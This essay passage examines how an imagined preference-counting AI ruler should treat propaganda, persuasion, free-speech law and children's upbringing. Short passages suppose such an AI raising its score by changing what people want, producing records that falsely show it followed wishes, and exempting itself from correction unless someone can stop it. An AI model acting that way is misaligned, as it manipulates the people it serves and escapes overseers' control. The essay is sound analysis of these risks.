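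None of this requires speech to be harmless. *On the Relation Between Chapters One and Two*, an article on the structure of Mill's book, calls it a mistake to treat communication as harmless, since it can ruin reputations and persuade people to commit antisocial acts. Mill would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow punishment for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Newspaper readers, unlike the mob, have time to hear a reply before anyone acts. An AI that acted within minutes of every change in opinion would leave none of its subjects that time, so slowing its decisions might do more good than restricting speech.

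### Scanlon on persuasion

In *A theory of freedom of expression*, an essay from 1972, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a limit on the reasons a state may give for restricting speech. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare emphasize that his principle concerns these justifications and does not sort acts of speech into protected and unprotected kinds. A state may not justify a restriction by pointing to either of two harms:

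- the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs because of what somebody said
- the harm that follows when speech convinces people that a harmful act is worth doing

Scanlon argued that autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting, so they could not accept a state with the authority to decide this for them. The state could still stop somebody from publishing a recipe for homemade nerve gas, because the recipe gives people a means of killing rather than a reason to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* contrasts this with defences of free speech that rest on its good consequences or its importance to democracy. Those defences could allow the state to restrict propaganda that did enough damage, whereas Scanlon's principle does not count that damage as a justification.

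The principle rules out the main reason an AI ruler would have for policing conversion. Suppose Dev convinces Chloe that the forest is worth keeping, the AI follows the new majority, and Ana loses her house. Ana's loss is real, but it happens because Chloe came to value something worthwhile.

Taken strictly, the principle would also protect the false pamphlet and make it hard to justify a law against false advertising. Concern for autonomy doesn't clearly support such broad protection. A cinema that flashes hidden advertisements changes what viewers want without letting them judge anything, and a liar controls the information other people reason with. Godfrey-Smith (2026), who uses the 1972 essay to argue for broad tolerance of expression, notes that Scanlon has since mostly disowned the essay.

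It seems easier to defend an AI that polices only methods that give people no chance to judge for themselves, such as subliminal images and threats, and allows methods that work by convincing them. But this would leave most of the effective propaganda untouched. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuaded people best by giving them information, much of it wrong.

### Freedom of thought in international law

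The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most of the world's states, treats belief and speech differently. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a belief. Article 19 protects both opinions and expression, but lets states restrict expression by law where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to ban propaganda for war, and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

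*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the UN General Assembly, is the first comprehensive attempt within the UN to spell out what freedom of thought covers. States may limit expression under certain conditions, but they may never interfere with thought, even in an emergency. Shaheed describes four possible parts of the right. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts or punish them for what they think, nobody may alter their thoughts in impermissible ways, and states may have a duty to create conditions in which people can think freely.

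This gives an AI ruler much more room to act against persuaders than against the people they persuade. It might lawfully fine the group that deprived Leo of sleep, but it could not force Leo to give up his new faith, and refusing to count his preferences might amount to punishing him for them. Reading minds to find out who had manipulated whom would breach the right not to reveal one's thoughts. Shaheed treats both coercive proselytism and measures against conversion as possible violations, so a general ban on conversion could be one too.

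The right may not cover preferences. Shaheed reports that the legal scholar Nita Farahany separates thoughts, which have rich content, from emotions, inclinations and preferences. Others reject the distinction, and the European Court of Human Rights has indicated that an intention to vote for a party can count as a thought. If Farahany's distinction prevailed, the law's strongest protection might not cover the preferences that an AI ruler counts.

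Shaheed separates three ways of altering thoughts that might violate the right. Coercion uses force or threats, modification acts directly on the brain without free and informed consent, and manipulation works through a person's psychology. The treaty's drafters did not regard moral or intellectual persuasion as coercion. To assess manipulation, Shaheed suggests asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, whether the influencer exploited greater power to promote one view and exclude others, and whether it caused harm. Dev's walks with Chloe easily pass these tests if she knows what he wants. A faction that owned the only broadcaster might fail the test about power even if everything it broadcast were true.

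### What European law bans in late 2026

The European Union has the most specific rules. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that a case must meet together:

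- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The result causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

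The EU's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. It can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because they won approval from the people who rated its answers. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, and its guidelines exclude lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the ban is interpreted.

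The requirement of significant harm excludes most political persuasion from the ban. The guidelines mainly concern physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that automated profiling for political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm. On its reading, the guidelines also allow appeals to emotion by a system that is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. The hidden campaign on basic income that Velez and colleagues ran would probably escape the ban, because a changed opinion about a welfare policy does not injure or impoverish the person who holds it. Under an AI ruler, enough changed opinions could lead to other people losing their homes, but the law does not clearly count that as harm caused by manipulation.

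In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It did not change the ban on manipulation. The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

A separate regulation on political advertising, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, has mostly applied since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label identifying them as political and showing who paid. Advertisers may target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before a vote. The regulation does not control the content of advertisements or cover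 opinions that people express without payment. Rules that ban very little speech can still greatly reduce it, as happened when Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU.

| Rule | What it prohibits | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 18 | Coercing people to hold or abandon a belief | Persuasion, including preaching |
| Covenant, Article 19 | Interfering with opinions, or restricting speech without a law and a listed need | Restrictions that pass those tests |
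| Covenant, Article 20 | Propaganda for war, and incitement through national, racial or religious hatred | All other propaganda |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Manipulation by people, and AI persuasion without such harm |
| Political advertising regulation | Unlabelled advertisements, targeting by sensitive data, and foreign sponsors shortly before a vote | The content of advertisements, and unpaid opinions |

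None of these rules would stop a preacher, a film director or Dev from converting people, and an AI ruler that wanted to prevent most conversion would have to go far beyond them. In another UN report, *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, Khan (2021) found that states' and companies' responses to disinformation had been inadequate and had also damaged human rights, which is a reason for caution.

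### What a 95 percent detector gets wrong

Suppose people send 10,000 messages about the land, of which 100 are manipulative, and the AI's detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It flags 95 of the manipulative messages and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 16 percent of the 590 flagged messages are manipulative.

If the AI blocks everything it flags, it will block about five honest messages for each manipulative one. This is worthwhile only if a manipulative message does more than 5.2 times as much damage as blocking an honest one. Higher stakes do not automatically favour blocking, because the loss of a true warning about floods might decide how the land is used for a century, just as a lie might.

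The result depends heavily on how common manipulation is. If 20 percent of messages were manipulative, 83 percent of the flagged messages would be manipulative. The same detector could therefore work well on the output of a known propaganda office and badly on private conversation, where someone who sent 20 honest messages a day would lose about one daily.

A better detector would help, but for 95 percent of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one honest message in 2,000 while still catching 95 percent of manipulation. If a second, independent check also flagged a message, the chance that the message was manipulative would rise from 16 to 78 percent. But the second check would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. For example, an angry but truthful account of a real killing may look like propaganda to both.

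Even the original detector is a strong deterrent, though. It lets through 95 percent of honest messages and 5 percent of manipulative ones, so a faction would choose manipulation only if it worked more than 19 times as well per message. As deterrence made manipulation rarer, a larger share of flags would be false. If manipulation fell to one message in 1,000, only about 2 percent of flagged messages would be manipulative.

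Factions could also rewrite a blocked message until some version passed. If every version had an independent 5 percent chance, 14 versions would give them slightly better than even odds of getting one through, and 45 would give them 90 percent. A language model could write that many in minutes. Honest people could rewrite their messages too, and most would need only one more attempt, but everyone would gradually learn to write what the detector allowed.

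### When the ruler decides what counts as propaganda

All these figures depend on the assumption that somebody already knows which messages are manipulative. People disagree about this, so the AI or its designers would have to choose a definition, and their choice would affect what people came to want.

Suppose 48 people support A and 52 support B. Each side's messages convert four people from the other side every year, so the totals stay the same. The AI then classifies half of B's messages as propaganda and blocks them. B now converts two people a year while A still converts four, and after two years A leads by 52 to 48. The AI then does what the majority created by its own filter wants.

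This could happen without the AI favouring A, because B's supporters might write more emotionally, or B's case might depend on moral appeals while A's depends on statistics. An AI with its own motives could do more harm. In the model by Carroll and colleagues, an AI can raise its score by changing what people want, and a filter would let it block any message that made people want something difficult to provide.

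In Baum's circularity argument, an AI needs a standard of good influence before it can know what society values. Blocking messages makes this problem harder to correct. If the AI only discounted certain preferences, a later reviewer could count them again under a different standard, but nobody can find out afterwards who would have changed their mind on reading a blocked message.

Letting people vote on what counts as propaganda would make a majority more valuable. The convert who gave A its majority would win A the land and the power to call B's arguments propaganda. Factions would then compete harder for that convert, so a policy meant to protect people from persuaders could strengthen the incentive to convert them. Shaheed reports a similar worry about any duty on states to create good conditions for free thought. Critics warn that a state could use the duty to justify controlling the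 flow of information, or even mass propaganda and re-education.

The designers could reduce the danger by writing a narrow definition in advance, limited to threats, hidden stimuli and lies about who is speaking. They could also test the filter by having writers make the same kind of appeal for each side, with equally good evidence, and checking whether it flagged both. This test would reveal many biases, though people would sometimes disagree about whether two appeals were equivalent.

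Juries could also protect speech. Suppose the AI may block a message only if ten of twelve people drawn by lot agree, and every juror votes to silence the other side. If B's supporters made up 52 percent of the population, they would fill at least ten seats less than 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent, they would do so 56 percent of the time, so juries would protect a large minority much better than a small one. This protection also requires the AI to obey the jury. The EU's AI Act lets each member state decide how far public authorities can be fined, and an AI with the final say could exempt itself unless its designers had given somebody else the power to stop it.

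### Lighter tools

Several tools avoid silencing anyone, or at least avoid judging what people say.

**Disclosure** lets people know who or what is trying to influence them. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one. It also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can read. The deadline for marking is August 2, 2026 for new systems and December 2 for older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). In July the European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) to explain these duties.

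Disclosure works best against impersonation. The Commission expects visible labels to reduce deception, but accepts that some techniques may distort people's decisions despite a notice. Labels also do little against arguments that people find convincing, such as those in the open conversations that Velez and colleagues tested.

**Spending limits** reduce the waste of a contest without deciding who is right. In Corchón's model, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of V, the value of winning. If the AI caps each at a tenth of V, both spend up to the cap and still have an even chance of winning, so total spending falls from 50 to 20 percent of V. But if one side secretly ignores the cap while the other obeys it, its best choice is to spend about 22 percent of V, which gives it a 68 percent chance of winning. Limits on money also don't cover volunteers' work, and they become less useful as AI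 makes each conversation cheaper. A cap can also be unfair to newcomers, who need to spend more to become known.

**Waiting periods** let the effects of persuasion fade before the AI acts. If they faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, a campaign that moved opinion by 10 points would gain only about 4 if the AI counted preferences a month after the campaign ended. If the AI banned all campaigning during that month, nobody could rebut a lie told on the last day, so it should still allow replies. Waiting does little against persuasion that lasts, and it does harm when a decision is urgent.

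**A right of reply** gives rivals access to the same audience. When the forest campaign says that the land floods, everyone who received the message also hears about the cheap drain. This makes the detector's mistakes much less serious, because an honest speaker who is wrongly flagged gets an unwanted reply but keeps the audience. If an unwanted reply does a tenth as much harm as silencing an honest speaker, replying to flagged messages is worthwhile even when a manipulative message does only about half as much harm as that silencing, provided the reply undoes the manipulative message's harm. Deciding who may reply is difficult, because a debate about land might have dozens of sides and people will not read dozens of answers. Replies may also do little for Ema, whose love of the shrine does not depend on a disputed fact.

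**Limits on AI persuasion** could remove AI's advantage over human persuaders without anyone having to judge what is true. An AI ruler could restrict political chatbots to human writing speed and message length. When Hackenburg and colleagues tried this, AI lost its lead over practised debaters. These limits would reduce accurate information as well as inaccurate information, and a campaigner could evade them by sending AI-written arguments under a human name. Scanlon's principle also does not make restricting machines easier to justify than restricting people, because it protects the listener's freedom to judge an argument, whoever or whatever wrote it.

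### Lowering the payoff instead

Policing both sides equally may not reduce the incentive to persuade. In Corchón's model, a side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If the AI blocks half of each side's messages, those shares do not change, and each side still spends a quarter of V, the value of winning. If the AI instead halves what the winner gets, each side spends half as much. Opinion in the model depends only on how the two campaigns compare, which exaggerates the difference between the two policies. If many people would keep their existing views unless persuaded, blocking messages would make persuasion less effective and reduce spending somewhat.

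An AI ruler could reduce what people gain from changing others' preferences by dividing resources in proportion to people's preferences, by giving everyone a fixed share, or by ensuring that no majority can have the minority's preferences excluded. None of these measures requires the AI to define propaganda, detect it or have access to anyone's thoughts. People could preach, advertise and argue as much as they liked, without the risk of being silenced because their speech was mistaken for propaganda.

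This approach has costs. It doesn't help Ben if an invented murder makes him hate his neighbours for years. It can't divide some decisions, such as whether uploaded minds count as people. It also reduces the reward for good arguments along with bad ones, whereas policing is at least meant to treat honest persuaders differently from liars. If the AI gave slave owners control over their own estates, the man whose story changed Thomas's mind could persuade nine owners in ten and still free nobody on the tenth estate.

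For most decisions about resources, reducing the incentive to reshape preferences still looks better than policing propaganda, because mistakes about what counts as propaganda then cannot bias the AI's later decisions. Disclosure and a right of reply would also help without silencing anyone. The case for bans is strongest for threats, hidden stimuli and impersonation, which people on every side can recognize even if they disagree about forests or shrines. Some questions, such as whether to allow slavery, should not depend on persuasion or property, so the designers would have to protect people from slavery whatever the majority or the owners wanted.

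## Who may shape a child's values under an AI ruler

A right of reply helps people who can compare two answers. Ema could not do that at six, when her parents were teaching her that the land was sacred. Whoever decides what a six-year-old hears also influences what an AI ruler will do once it counts her preferences. The authority to decide could go to her parents, the political community, the adult she will become, or the AI.

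### Parents

The political theorist William Galston defends parental authority as part of what he calls expressive liberty, the freedom to live by one's own beliefs about what gives life meaning. For many people, living by a faith includes raising children in it. Parents also tend to love their children and to know them better than officials do. Under an AI ruler, dividing this authority among a hundred million homes has the further advantage of preventing a faction from reaching a whole generation by capturing a ministry of education.

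The law strongly supports parents' claim to shape their children's values. In Article 18(4) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states undertake to respect parents' liberty to have their children's religious and moral education follow the parents' own convictions. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), three Amish fathers had taken their children out of school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16, because they thought high school would expose the children to worldly values. The US Supreme Court agreed that high school would substantially interfere with the children's religious development, and held that the constitutional right to practise one's religion entitled the families to an exemption.

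In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to lessons in public schools. Montgomery County, Maryland, had approved five storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children aged about 5 to 11. The school board at first told parents when teachers would use the books and let children sit out. It stopped doing so within a year, partly because the many opt-outs were disrupting classes. Muslim and Christian parents sued, and the Court ruled 6–3 that the board must notify them and let their children opt out while the lawsuit continued. It held that a government burdens parents' religious exercise when it makes their children attend lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to instil.

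The Court reasoned in part that young children tend to accept whatever moral message a teacher gives them. But they also tend to accept what their parents tell them, and one board member had wondered whether a pupil who asked to opt out was "parroting dogma" from home. The premise therefore favours parents only if they already have the better claim to shape a child's values.

Lower courts have kept the right fairly narrow. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the Second Circuit upheld New York's vaccination rule because it does not affect what children are taught to believe. The state had fined the Amish schools in the case $118,000. Totenberg and Hopz (2026), in *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*, report that in December the Supreme Court also refused a Maine parent's request for a vaccine exemption. American parents are therefore best protected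 in shaping their children's values, which is the part of upbringing that an AI ruler would reward factions for controlling.

The hardest case for parental authority is a child who disagrees. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in part in *Yoder*, pointed out that only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school. He wanted the courts to hear from the others because their future was at stake. The question returned in 2026 in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, which concerned a policy that restricted schools from telling parents about a child's gender identity without the child's consent. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules for Parents in Transgender Stay Appeal*, the Court found that parents who objected were likely to win. Keaveney (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, describes the dispute as a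 conflict between parents' right to instil values and transgender children's right to declare their own identities.

Parents also don't always agree with each other. Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions* (2026) summarizes an article by the law professor L. Joe Dunman. Dunman asks how courts should decide when a mother and father have equal rights and opposite wishes, and whether children have any right to direct their own religious lives, but offers no firm answers.

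### The political community

Ema's preferences will help decide whether Ana gets a house, so Ana has some claim to a say in how Ema learns to think about other people. The political theorist Amy Gutmann argues more generally in *Democratic Education* (1987) that children's education is everyone's business because they grow up to govern one another. She would divide authority over it among parents, citizens and professional teachers, and would place two limits on all of them. Her principle of nonrepression forbids using education to stop children from considering rival views of the good life and the good society, and her principle of nondiscrimination forbids denying any child an education good enough to let them take part in politics.

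Justice Sonia Sotomayor took a similar view of schools in her *Mahmoud* dissent. According to Religion News Service, she argued that encountering beliefs contrary to one's own does not violate anyone's religious freedom, and that children in a democracy need "practice living in our multicultural society".

Gutmann's principle of nonrepression clearly rules out Nazi schools. It is much harder to apply to Montgomery County, where an elected board chose the books and the objecting parents had failed to persuade it. The board could say that the books introduced children to families they might otherwise never hear about. The parents could point to the board's guidance for teachers. If a child said that a character born a girl can't be a boy, the guidance suggested replying, "That comment is hurtful". Each side could accuse the other of repression, and the principle does not specify who should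 judge.

This gap would become dangerous under an AI ruler that obeyed majorities, because a majority that controls the schools can help produce the next majority. In the earlier example, a group grew from 10 to 35 percent of society in one generation by controlling the schools. Gutmann's limits would protect the minority only if someone outside the majority could enforce them.

### The child's future self

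The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. A small child can't yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, but adults can destroy them before she is old enough to do so. Feinberg called these rights-in-trust. He thought education should send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible, so that they can choose the life that suits them. This view is attractive because it gives priority to the person who has to live the life.

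Article 14 of the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, goes some way in this direction. It gives the child freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Parents have the right and duty to guide the child in exercising that freedom, in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Article 18(4) of the Covenant mentions only the parents' convictions. A court could reconcile the two articles for a four-year-old, but it would have more trouble doing so for a fifteen-year-old who had stopped believing.

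Matthew Clayton, in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), asks more of parents than Feinberg does. Liberals commonly hold that a state should not impose a religion, because citizens do not choose their state, cannot easily leave it, and live under its power. Clayton observes that the same is true of children in a family. He concludes that parents may teach children to treat others justly, but should not raise them in a religion or any other complete view of how to live.

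Whatever its moral merits, this restraint would be hard to sustain under an AI ruler. In Bisin and Verdier's model, if one of two groups stops trying to pass on its values and the other continues, the whole population eventually holds the second group's values. Unless all parents held back, those who did would therefore lose influence to those who didn't. An AI could enforce restraint on all parents only by monitoring what they said to their children at home.

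The deeper difficulty is that a child's upbringing helps determine who her future self will be. The adult Ema will thank her parents if they raise her to love the shrine, but she will thank the foresters if they raise her instead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a young child as something between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. There may be no answer to whether a small child would, at heart, reject the virtue of sharing.

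Feinberg replied that children show a temperament and preferences from early on. Adults can build on these, and the child can take over more of the shaping each year. This is a good guide to whether a girl should play football or the violin. It helps less with the shrine, because few young children are inclined either way on whether land is sacred. Trying to keep every option open also rules some out. A child who spends a month on each of twelve instruments will probably never be a concert violinist, and one who samples twelve religions may never know what it is like to grow up in one.

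Feinberg's view is, however, clear about extreme cases. In Ethical Systems' *Against the “Value Alignment” of Future Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a button that parents could press during a child's infancy to make the child grow up as their "value-clone", with the same religion, politics and way of life. He thinks pressing it would grossly violate the child's autonomy. He argues that superintelligent AI systems, like children, should have some freedom to form their own values rather than share their makers'.

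He also argues that children's values are often better than their parents', because each generation can keep what its elders learned and correct some of their mistakes. He expects this slow improvement only if nothing works against it, and factions competing to indoctrinate children might well work against it. His argument from autonomy doesn't depend on this improvement, because it would apply even if the parents' values were better.

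### The AI ruler

An AI with no church or party to promote might seem the safest guardian for children. It could notice cruelty that neighbours miss, correct biased textbooks, and give every child a tutor that followed the child's interests. If it kept every faction away from children, none could gain by converting them.

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis warned of a generation that learns to control human nature completely, so that a few "conditioners" can decide what all later people will value. Lewis thought good teachers resemble old birds teaching young ones to fly, because they pass on a morality that they must follow too. The conditioners are more like poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Later generations would be weaker, however advanced their machines, because the conditioners would already have decided how people would use those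 machines.

A preference-responsive AI would be an unusual conditioner because it would later obey the people it had raised. That would not make it safe, since it could raise its score by changing what people want, as the AI that converted Bob did. An AI that brought up every child could produce a contented society that asked for very little, and its records would show that it had followed everyone's wishes.

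Carlsmith takes Lewis's worry seriously but thinks his argument applies too broadly. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and thought that only people guided by it could shape others without tyranny. If no such law exists, then by Lewis's reasoning even a parent who teaches a child to share is a tyrant. Carlsmith thinks it matters more whether the person being influenced consents, understands what is happening and can refuse, and whether the influence works through arguments or by directly altering the brain. An objective morality would not settle the matter either, because forcing people to accept true values would still be wrong.

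These tests work well for adults, but a six-year-old can't give informed consent to an upbringing, so an AI would also need limits on what it may teach. One of Carlsmith's examples suggests where to draw them. Suppose the only way to stop a Nazi from killing five children is to shoot him with a dart that permanently makes him kind. Carlsmith thinks this is permissible, but he takes a very different view of using the dart on a peaceful eccentric who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden. By the same reasoning, an AI could insist that every child learn not to attack or threaten people, while leaving the choice between forest and shrine to others.

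Giving control to humanity as a whole would not fully answer Lewis's concern. Carlsmith notes that even a global, democratic decision about future values would involve very few people compared with the number who would later live with it.

### Infants in CEV

Yudkowsky cited infants as one reason not to start with individual domains. He suggested that under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), humanity might define a range of acceptable minds and require everyone outside that range to grow into it, much as a six-year-old would have to reach 18 before deciding what to become next. He also expected most people to accept that others can sometimes affect us without our consent, and thought this too basic a part of human life to give up lightly.

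Arbital would count very young children, on the grounds that ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead, and that the children's relatives might take offence. But the AI can't work out what a baby would want as a reflective adult without imagining how the baby grows up. If it assumes the upbringing that the parents intend, a couple with six babies can add six idealized adults to the count who are likely to share their outlook. If it assumes some other upbringing, the designers have to choose it. Counting infants this way protects their interests, but it could give a faction with few supporters a reason to have babies just before the AI runs.

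### Changing when and how children count

The AI could ignore children's preferences. For a single irreversible decision, this removes any reason to convert a child, because her preferences will never count. But it also gives adults a reason to shift burdens onto children, who have no say. A plan that used up the soil in sixty years would suit most voters over forty, and the quarter of humanity under fifteen could not vote against it. Most parents would object on their children's behalf, but people without children might not.

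The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents should cast proxy votes for their children. Converting a six-year-old girl would then gain nobody a vote until she was old enough to vote for herself, because her parents would cast her vote whatever she thought. But parents would become much more valuable converts. If each parent cast half of a child's vote, a father of four would control three votes, compared with one for a childless neighbour.

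Proxies would also reward births immediately. In the earlier example, group A has ten of society's 100 adults and 20 of its 110 children, so proxies would raise A's share of the votes from 10 percent to just over 14 percent. That share would include votes for the four children who will leave the group, and A would keep those votes until they grow up.

Counting people only from adulthood avoids both problems but leaves most of the incentive to convert children. If a faction converts a six-year-old girl who will live to 80, it gains 62 years of support instead of 74. A faction that values all years equally loses only 16 percent of the benefit, while one that discounts the future by 5 percent a year loses about 45 percent. The rule would therefore do much more to discourage politicians who want quick results than churches that plan for centuries.

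If the AI counted people's preferences only from age 18, factions would rush to influence them just before that birthday. The AI could instead count people's preferences once they passed a test of maturity, but then factions would fight over the test. Those whose young people failed most often would call it biased, possibly with good reason.

### Guaranteed exposure and the right to leave

The AI could keep counting preferences the same way and make children harder to capture. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described one way to do this in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagined a world with plenty of empty islands, where anybody can found a community with its own rules. Strict believers can live under strict laws, but a central government called UniGov stops communities from attacking one another and makes sure that people can leave.

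This removes the reason to convert strangers to govern them, because winning over people on another island does not change the law at home. As with fixed shares, people who care how strangers live would still have a motive to convert them. Each community also has a strong reason to hold on to its children, who never chose to live there.

Alexander admits he has no elegant solution for children. They may not know they can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray their families. So UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a representative to teach every child a class about the other communities and where to go if they want to leave.

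Guaranteed exposure of this kind makes isolation less rewarding, since a community can no longer keep its children merely by hiding the alternatives. But it also gives factions a reason to seek control of the class. Suppose 200 closed communities have 500 children each, and a faction gains control of the class. If slanted lessons win over 8 percent of the 100,000 children, the median rate for China's new textbooks, the faction gains 8,000 supporters, while a community that kept all its own children would have only 500. The designers could reduce this danger by letting each community write the lesson about itself and by choosing the order of lessons by lot.

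The parents who sued in *Mahmoud* might object even to a class that plainly describes how other people live. The Supreme Court left some room for such a class, because it said that judges should consider the children's age and whether a school presents material neutrally or presses them to conform. A plain description for twelve-year-olds would have a better chance of surviving a challenge than a celebration for five-year-olds. However, the Court also said that calling a lesson mere exposure does not settle whether it interferes with a child's religious development.

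A right to leave stops a community from keeping members by force, but it also gives the community a reason to make leaving harder in other ways, such as shunning those who go or teaching no skills that outsiders would pay for. Galston therefore sets conditions for a meaningful right of exit. People must know about other ways of life, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and be able to take part in at least one of them. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the strong parental authority he also defends. For example, the two years of high school that the Amish fathers refused might have been what a child needed to manage outside the community.

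A right to leave would also benefit recruiters. An unhappy fifteen-year-old girl who moves to another island takes her future vote and any share of resources she has with her, so rival communities would have a reason to look for unhappy teenagers and make them unhappier. In Alexander's story, the first option on every child's list is UniGov's own neutral capital. The AI could require young people to spend a year somewhere like that before they joined a rival group, and could forbid them to sign over their share. Whoever ran the capital would then have a year to influence them, so the capital would need the same safeguards as the class.

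None of this helps a four-year-old, who can't follow the class or ask to leave. What happens to her depends almost entirely on the child-rearing laws, which someone has to write before the AI can enforce them. If those laws forbid only violence, neglect and keeping a child from learning that other people live differently, families as different as Ema's and a forester's could live under them. But if a majority can add to the laws at will, every faction will have a reason to write its own view of a good childhood into them.
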